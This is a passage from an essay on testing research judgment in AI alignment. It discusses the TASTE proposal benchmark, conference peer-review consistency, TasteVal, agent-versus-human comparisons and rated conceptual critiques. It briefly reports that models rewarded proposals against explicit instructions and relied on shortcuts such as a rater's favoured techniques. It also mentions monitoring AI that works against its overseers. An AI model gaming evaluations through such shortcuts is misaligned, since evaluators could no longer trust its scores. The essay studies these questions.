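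More varied funding would make it safer to disagree. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo criticised Resolution over events that had made him less hopeful about it as a place for open-ended thinking. He didn't intend to be less outspoken himself, but thought such events made it risky for younger and less independently wealthy researchers to follow the truth wherever it led. This is only his side of the dispute. Even so, a researcher with several possible employers risks less by contradicting one of them. But each funder may end up supporting its own community, whose members agree with each other and rarely meet anyone who doesn't.

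## Testing whether someone has research judgment

Two newcomers may give the same answers even though one has learned a mentor's reasons and the other only the mentor's verdicts. Whether an examiner can tell them apart depends partly on what the examiner compares their answers with. The examiner can score people by how often their judgments match those of experts (an agreement test) or by what happened when somebody carried out the research (an outcome test).

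An agreement test can show that a learner has picked up the experts' judgments, but the learner scores just as well if the experts are wrong. An outcome test can show who was right, as long as people agree on what the outcome was. The laser builders had such a test, but the early gravitational-wave physicists didn't, which left them in the experimenters' regress. Outcomes can also come too late to be useful. A student choosing a supervisor in 1975 couldn't wait until gravitational waves were detected in 2015 to see whose judgment was best. Collins told Physics Today that the experimental search took nearly 50 years, and that the physicists who worked on it probably expected to die before anyone found a gravitational wave.

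### Passing as a physicist

Collins once took an agreement test himself. After three decades among gravitational-wave physicists, he could follow and join in their arguments, but he could not do their calculations or build a detector. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), he and Robert Evans, a fellow sociologist at Cardiff University, call this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a specialism without the ability to practise it. People acquire it by talking with specialists for a long time. Collins and Evans call the ability to do the work contributory expertise.

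Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game. A judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, one a real member and one pretending to be. If judges can't tell them apart, the pretender has passed. In 2006 a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions that needed no calculation. One asked whether a laser detector could pick up a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink without changing shape. Collins, a sociologist, and a second physicist answered them, and nine researchers in the field compared the two sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell which came from the physicist, and two picked Collins.

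The game seems to detect whether someone has been immersed in a group's talk. In related trials, colour-blind people usually passed as people with normal colour vision, having heard others talk about colour all their lives. People without perfect pitch, who had rarely heard anyone discuss what it is like, did badly when they pretended to have it.

A newcomer who passed as an alignment researcher would therefore have learned how alignment researchers argue, which is an achievement and probably necessary for spotting a bad objection. But the physicist asked Collins how detectors respond to waves, not which detector was worth building, so Collins's success is little evidence that he could have chosen good projects. The conformist student who has picked up a research group's every phrase and verdict might also pass.

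The game would be more revealing if players tried to pass as supporters of a view they reject, as in the "ideological Turing test" that the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. A follower of Christiano could try to pass as a follower of Yudkowsky, and the other way round. Someone who knew only that the other side says "default" where their own side says "strange" would soon run out of answers. Passing would show that the person could follow the reasons on both sides, though not which side was right.

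### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The most detailed agreement test of research judgment in AI safety is *TASTE*, a benchmark for AI models. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built it to measure how often models prefer the same research proposals as experienced safety researchers. They first had to measure how often the researchers agreed with each other, which is the part most relevant to human judgment.

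Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. All were for empirical projects, such as ways to monitor an AI that may be working against its overseers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked backwards from each proposal to a question that might have prompted it. For 45 of these questions, the model then wrote many new proposals and kept the best three for each after several rounds of selection. This left 135 new proposals for the researchers to compare.

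Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, four to each question. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5, where 5 meant comparable to one from a full-time safety researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. The four raters for each question then split into two pairs, which each spent an hour discussing their disagreements, and everyone revised their scores.

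Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement.

| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
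| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, one experienced researcher's preference between two proposals was almost no help in predicting another's. Discussion didn't improve this overall, only among researchers who were strongly confident afterwards, and they supplied 65 of the 353 preferences. Talking to one colleague evidently didn't move most researchers towards a view that people outside the conversation shared, though it may have taught them when to trust their own view.

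### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17 per cent of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Both found the text confusing in 6 per cent, and 5 per cent came from uncertainty about how far the proposal answered the question. A careful conversation can clear up most disagreements of these four kinds, which together make up 37 per cent of the total.

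Differences in judgment were somewhat more common. In 23 per cent of cases the researchers disagreed about factual questions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI would behave. In 21 per cent they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. The remaining 19 per cent had other causes.

Experiments might reduce disagreements about facts, but it is less clear what would settle a disagreement about whether a long shot at an important problem is better than a safe project on a minor one. Two researchers with equally good judgment could answer differently, and at least one of them would then lose points on a test that scores agreement.

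### What the filtering removes

Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases, because a benchmark would be useless for scoring anyone if other experts rejected its labels half the time. They used only strongly confident judgments made after discussion in which the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs. Of nearly a thousand strongly confident preferences, 166 had a two-point gap. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

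On these pairs, they estimate that other researchers agree with the label 77 per cent of the time. For 42 of the pairs, no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so this estimate mixes scores from different people, some of whom may be harsher markers. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent.

These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but they mean that the 77 per cent figure doesn't measure how much safety researchers agree. The filter discards the disputed cases, where good judgment is scarcest and most useful. A student who scored well on the 92 pairs would have learned to recognise proposals that one researcher is sure are much better or worse than others. We still wouldn't know whether the student could choose between two proposals that experts disagree about.

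The proposals were also all empirical. Researchers may well disagree more about conceptual proposals, since they can't expect an experiment to correct their assumptions about future AI. Ten people recruited from two organisations can't represent the whole field either.

### How models fail the test

The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time. Nearly all the others, including models that lead on tests of practical work, scored close enough to 50 per cent that they could have been guessing. The lowest score was about 41 per cent.

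With only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily move ten points by luck. But a score reliably below chance would mean that the model's choices depended on some real difference between the proposals, and that it favoured the opposite of what the researchers did. Baig and colleagues found one such pattern. They had told both researchers and models not to reward a proposal for answering the question it was written for, but the models still rewarded this. When they hid the question, the models' scores on pairs that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs that didn't share a question, which suggests that it did very badly on the other 18.

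Baig and colleagues also gave the models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, hoping to improve their judgment. Some models improved, but their explanations showed that they were relying on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to like. A student who rejects a proposal because "she never likes panels" makes the same mistake. An examiner who saw only the score would not notice the shortcut, at least until a case came up where the favourite technique was a bad choice.

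### What conference reviewers agree on

Agreement was also weak when machine-learning researchers judged finished papers. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme of the conference now called NeurIPS, had two independent committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26 per cent, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23 per cent of them, and one again rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

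The 2021 committees agreed 77 per cent of the time, the same figure as for the final TASTE pairs, but the two aren't equivalent because the rates of agreement expected by chance differ. Committees that accepted a quarter of papers at random would both accept 6.25 per cent and both reject 56.25 per cent, so they would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. The 2021 committees achieved about 40 per cent of the possible improvement on chance, because (77 − 62.5) ÷ (100 − 62.5) ≈ 0.39. The corresponding figure is 54 per cent for the filtered TASTE pairs and only 6 per cent for the researchers' unfiltered first impressions.

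The safety researchers had a harder task in some ways, because they saw short proposals without results and a model had already weeded out the weakest. Conference reviewers see every submission, including the bad papers, which are easier to agree on. Cortes and Lawrence's follow-up of the 2014 papers, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), supports this. Rejected papers with higher review scores later collected more citations elsewhere, but scores and later citations were unrelated among accepted papers. The reviewers could recognise poor work but couldn't predict which of the good papers would matter, or at least which would be cited.

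If safety researchers are similar, a newcomer may be able to learn which ideas are bad from almost any competent mentor, but learning which of the remaining ideas is best would depend much more on the mentor.

### When somebody does the research

Even experts' ratings of a research idea can be a poor guide to how it will turn out when someone tries it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had experts in language processing rate research ideas without knowing who wrote them. The experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of other experts. In a follow-up the next year, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers rated the resulting papers. Scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

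Jiaxin Wen and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They showed experts two ideas for the same task and asked which had scored better on benchmarks. The experts chose correctly about 49 per cent of the time, and a model that Wen and colleagues had trained on the results of earlier papers did so 64 per cent of the time. A student who learned to match these experts perfectly would therefore do no better than chance at picking the idea that scored higher. Benchmark scores are only one reason to prefer an idea, however, and the experts may have been better at recognising which ideas were interesting.

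*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) offers a fuller outcome test of research taste, though it leaves out the choice of problem. The person or model under test receives one of eight open-ended AI research problems, designs an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. The same coding agent does the programming for everyone, so the test doesn't reward better coding. Each attempt ends after 40 hours on an advanced AI chip or 120 hours in total.

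The score is a ratio of computing time. If an expert needed 23 hours of experiments to reach a result and a model needed ten, the model would score 2.3. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did. There were 24 experts altogether but as few as two on a problem, so each comparison was with the best of a small group. The 95 per cent range is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be much smaller.

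How fast models seem to be improving depends on the measure. The best models' advantage in computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after years of doubling every 14 months. Their advantage in the quality of the final result has shown no such acceleration.

The design would work just as well for people. A training programme could give newcomers a research problem before and after three months with a mentor, and let a coding agent run the experiments both times. This would give the programme stronger evidence than scholars' ratings of their own taste, which are most of the evidence MATS has.

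### One good guess against many attempts

Chen and colleagues compared AI agents with human researchers on alignment problems. They asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years of work in technical AI safety to propose training methods that would reduce failures such as sycophancy. The researchers had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the study's ten failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks as the agents' methods.

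They scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. A method that raised a model from 60 to 80 per cent closed half the gap. They then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, and rejected methods that made the model noticeably less capable. This standard was so demanding that on three of the seven failures, none of the human ideas both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

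On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. This doesn't clearly show that the researchers had worse judgment, and Chen and colleagues decline to call it a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and received a score each time. Suppose a method chosen with little judgment had a 2 per cent chance of beating the best human idea. With 150 independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 95 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. Some of the winning scores will also have been high by luck.

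A second experiment in the study tested the choice of directions more directly. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own directions in another 30. Both sets did about equally well. This suggests that a good starting direction adds little when a researcher can easily test many alternatives and drop the ones that fail. It doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because all the agents had read the same survey of earlier research.

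These tests are poorly suited to conceptual alignment. Chen and colleagues chose their failures because public benchmarks already existed for them, and they cite eliciting a model's hidden knowledge, the subject of the Alignment Research Center's contest, as a harder kind of task to supervise. TasteVal needs problems that can be scored within days. Neither method could rank two researchers who disagree about whether debate will still work on a superintelligence.

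### How long a track record takes

Even when the outcomes of projects are known, a few of them are weak evidence of judgment. Suppose a researcher correctly predicts whether a project will succeed 60 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this from coin tossing, with a 5 per cent risk of mistaking luck for skill, an examiner would need about 150 of the researcher's predictions, which would take 75 years to collect at two projects a year.

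The examiner can get more judgments by asking about other people's projects, as Nanda and Olah both suggest for practice. The examiner can also use a quicker substitute for the outcome, but this may change what is being tested. *IdeaTaste* had language models read papers published up to 2025 and propose what to do next, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were much worse at anticipating the concrete approaches.

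This test measures agreement with a research community a year later, although it looks like an outcome test because the answers come from a later date. A model that predicted a misguided trend would score well, while a researcher who recognized the trend's flaws would score badly. Citations have the same weakness, since people cite what their colleagues are already discussing.

Choosing a question may also be a separate skill from answering it well. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. The comparison covers only one scholar in one field, but it fits Nanda's point that people get far more practice at designing experiments than at choosing projects. It is also a reason not to treat a high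 TasteVal score as evidence of good judgment in general.

### Training a model to imitate Bob

It might be possible to copy an expert's judgment even if nobody can write it down or check it against outcomes. Carlsmith discusses training an AI on a top alignment researcher's work until people trust it to do what the researcher would do, even on questions where they can't evaluate the answer. He considers it very much an open question whether this would work, even in principle. Developers could train the AI only on what the researcher had written or said, not on the researcher's thoughts, and one person may not produce enough material.

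Testing whether it had worked would be fairly easy. Bob and the model could each judge the same 200 new proposals. Bob would need to judge some of them again several months later, because he won't always agree with himself. If he gave the same verdict 85 per cent of the time, a model that matched him 83 per cent of the time would be about as consistent with Bob as he is with himself.

Success would make Bob's judgment explicit in one of Collins's senses, since somebody would have built a machine that does the task, but it wouldn't give students a written explanation to learn from. A researcher could, however, test the model far more extensively than Bob. They could show it a thousand versions of one proposal, changing a single feature each time, and find out which changes reverse the verdict. If the model always rejected proposals in which the same AI produced and checked the work, the researcher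 could ask Bob whether he had been following that rule. This might uncover what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge.

The resulting rules might be disappointing. In TASTE, the models that learned from examples picked up which techniques a researcher favoured, and a model of Bob could do the same while matching him on nearly every ordinary proposal. It would then fail on new kinds of proposal, for which people would need it most. Or the researcher might find no short rule at all, which would be some evidence that Bob's judgment can't be put into a manual, although a more persistent researcher might still find such a rule.

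Carlsmith also raises the question of who Bob should be, since researchers disagree about which alignment work is good. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe Yudkowsky or Christiano. Perfect imitations of both men would presumably keep arguing. Yudkowsky also objects that an AI couldn't successfully simulate him without becoming dangerous, because it would have to reflect on its own aims as he does. Even if he is wrong about that, an imitation can at best preserve one person's judgment, including its mistakes.

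### Rating objections instead of conclusions

One existing test does deal with conceptual arguments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected short texts defending positions on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics, along with critiques of each text. They reasoned that people who disagree about whether a position is true may still agree about how good an objection to it is, particularly when they can see what the position's defender has already said.

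One text in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This sounds right but fails, because the premise only reports a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique is that the second premise is a moral claim, because it implies, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

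Three raters gave the failed critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the better one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a strong model in 2025, gave the failed critique 0.9 and praised its insight. The example is small, but it convincingly shows that people can tell a valid objection from one that only resembles it, without running an experiment or first agreeing about ethics.

Raters score how central the attacked point is to the position, how strongly the critique attacks it, and how correct and clear the critique is. Scoring centrality and strength separately is useful in principle, since a strong attack on a side issue shouldn't count for much. But the raters often couldn't agree on how to distinguish the two, so Cooper and colleagues multiply the two scores when they compare raters. A critique that scores 0.9 for strength and 0.3 for centrality gets 0.27, as does one with the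 scores reversed.

As a check on the ratings, four people independently rated 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours meeting to discuss their differences, and were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Before the discussion, a rater's scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards they differed by 0.06 to 0.07, partly because each rater's own scores count towards that average. The scores from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17.

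Most of the raters' large disagreements arose because they read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail, and nearly all of these disagreements shrank. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. Three large disagreements remained. In one, each side still found the other's reading of the text implausible. Another depended on whether an imagined example was intuitively compelling, and the third on whether the position's author had already allowed for the objection.

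These raters agreed with each other much more than the TASTE researchers did. The tasks differ in too many ways to say exactly why, but judging whether an objection succeeds against a given text is narrower than judging whether a project is worth months of work. The critiques also varied more in quality, and the raters had worked together on the project. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

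Models show a similar contrast. By August 2026 Cooper and colleagues had expanded the dataset to 1,461 critiques and combined it with two other tests into an index of conceptual reasoning. Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6 points, against an estimated ceiling of about 91, but scored near chance on TASTE. Recognising a valid objection may therefore be a largely separate ability from recognising a promising direction. If that holds for people too, practising builder/breaker might do little to improve a student's choice of projects.

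The high scores call for caution. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and most have no second rating, so a model that does well mainly agrees with one person. A model could also score well on the original dataset by recognising the style, because long critiques by the project's members were almost always strong and those written by models were disproportionately weak.

Another test in the index checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, which requires no expert opinion. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that debate will work can't consistently think there is a 40 per cent chance that it will both work and be used by companies, because the second claim includes the first. An examiner could catch a student in such a contradiction by asking the two questions a week apart. A contradiction proves that something is wrong with the student's reasoning,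 but passing the test is only weak evidence of good judgment, since people can be consistently mistaken.

### What a test of conceptual judgment would need

Aunt Dahlia's syllogism suggests a way to test whether someone has learned the reason for a verdict or only the verdict. An examiner could take an alignment proposal and an objection that defeats it, then alter the proposal so that the objection no longer applies. The two panels of five AI debaters, one with members trained alike and the other with members trained very differently, would make such a pair. The student would say whether the worry about shared faults defeats each proposal. Someone who always raises that worry will get one proposal in every pair wrong, and someone who guesses at random will get both right only a quarter of the time.

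The counterexamples from the Alignment Research Center's contest would supply plenty of material, but they are public, so the examiner would have to use new variations. The judges should include people who disagree about alignment in general. If a critic and a defender of debate both accept that an objection fails, loyalty is a less likely explanation for their agreement. The most persuasive judge might be the proposal's own author, who has a strong motive to resist objections but sometimes concedes them.

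Such a test would still cover only objections that somebody has already thought of. To test whether people can find new ones, the examiner could hand out unpublished proposals and count the objections that their authors hadn't foreseen but came to accept. The examiner would have to weigh this count against the number of bad objections, because otherwise the best strategy would be to object to everything.

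The ability to choose research directions is harder to test, because the examiner needs to know how those directions turned out. Some conceptual questions can eventually be tested by experiment, as Carlsmith notes of once-theoretical claims about deceptive AI. But an examiner can't simply ask people those questions if they already know the results. A language model whose training data ended before the experiments could take the test, but its answers would show how good the model's judgment is, rather than any person's.

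To test research judgment, people would have to record their judgments now. Researchers could each list which current proposals they expect to survive their first serious experiments, which objections those experiments will bear out, and how confident they are. Their students could do the same, with and without having seen the mentor's list. In five years, some of the questions would have answers, which might show whether students who agreed with their mentors were also right. The questions easiest to test on existing models would be answered first. A researcher could do well on all of those and still be wrong about superintelligence, where the judgments matter most.
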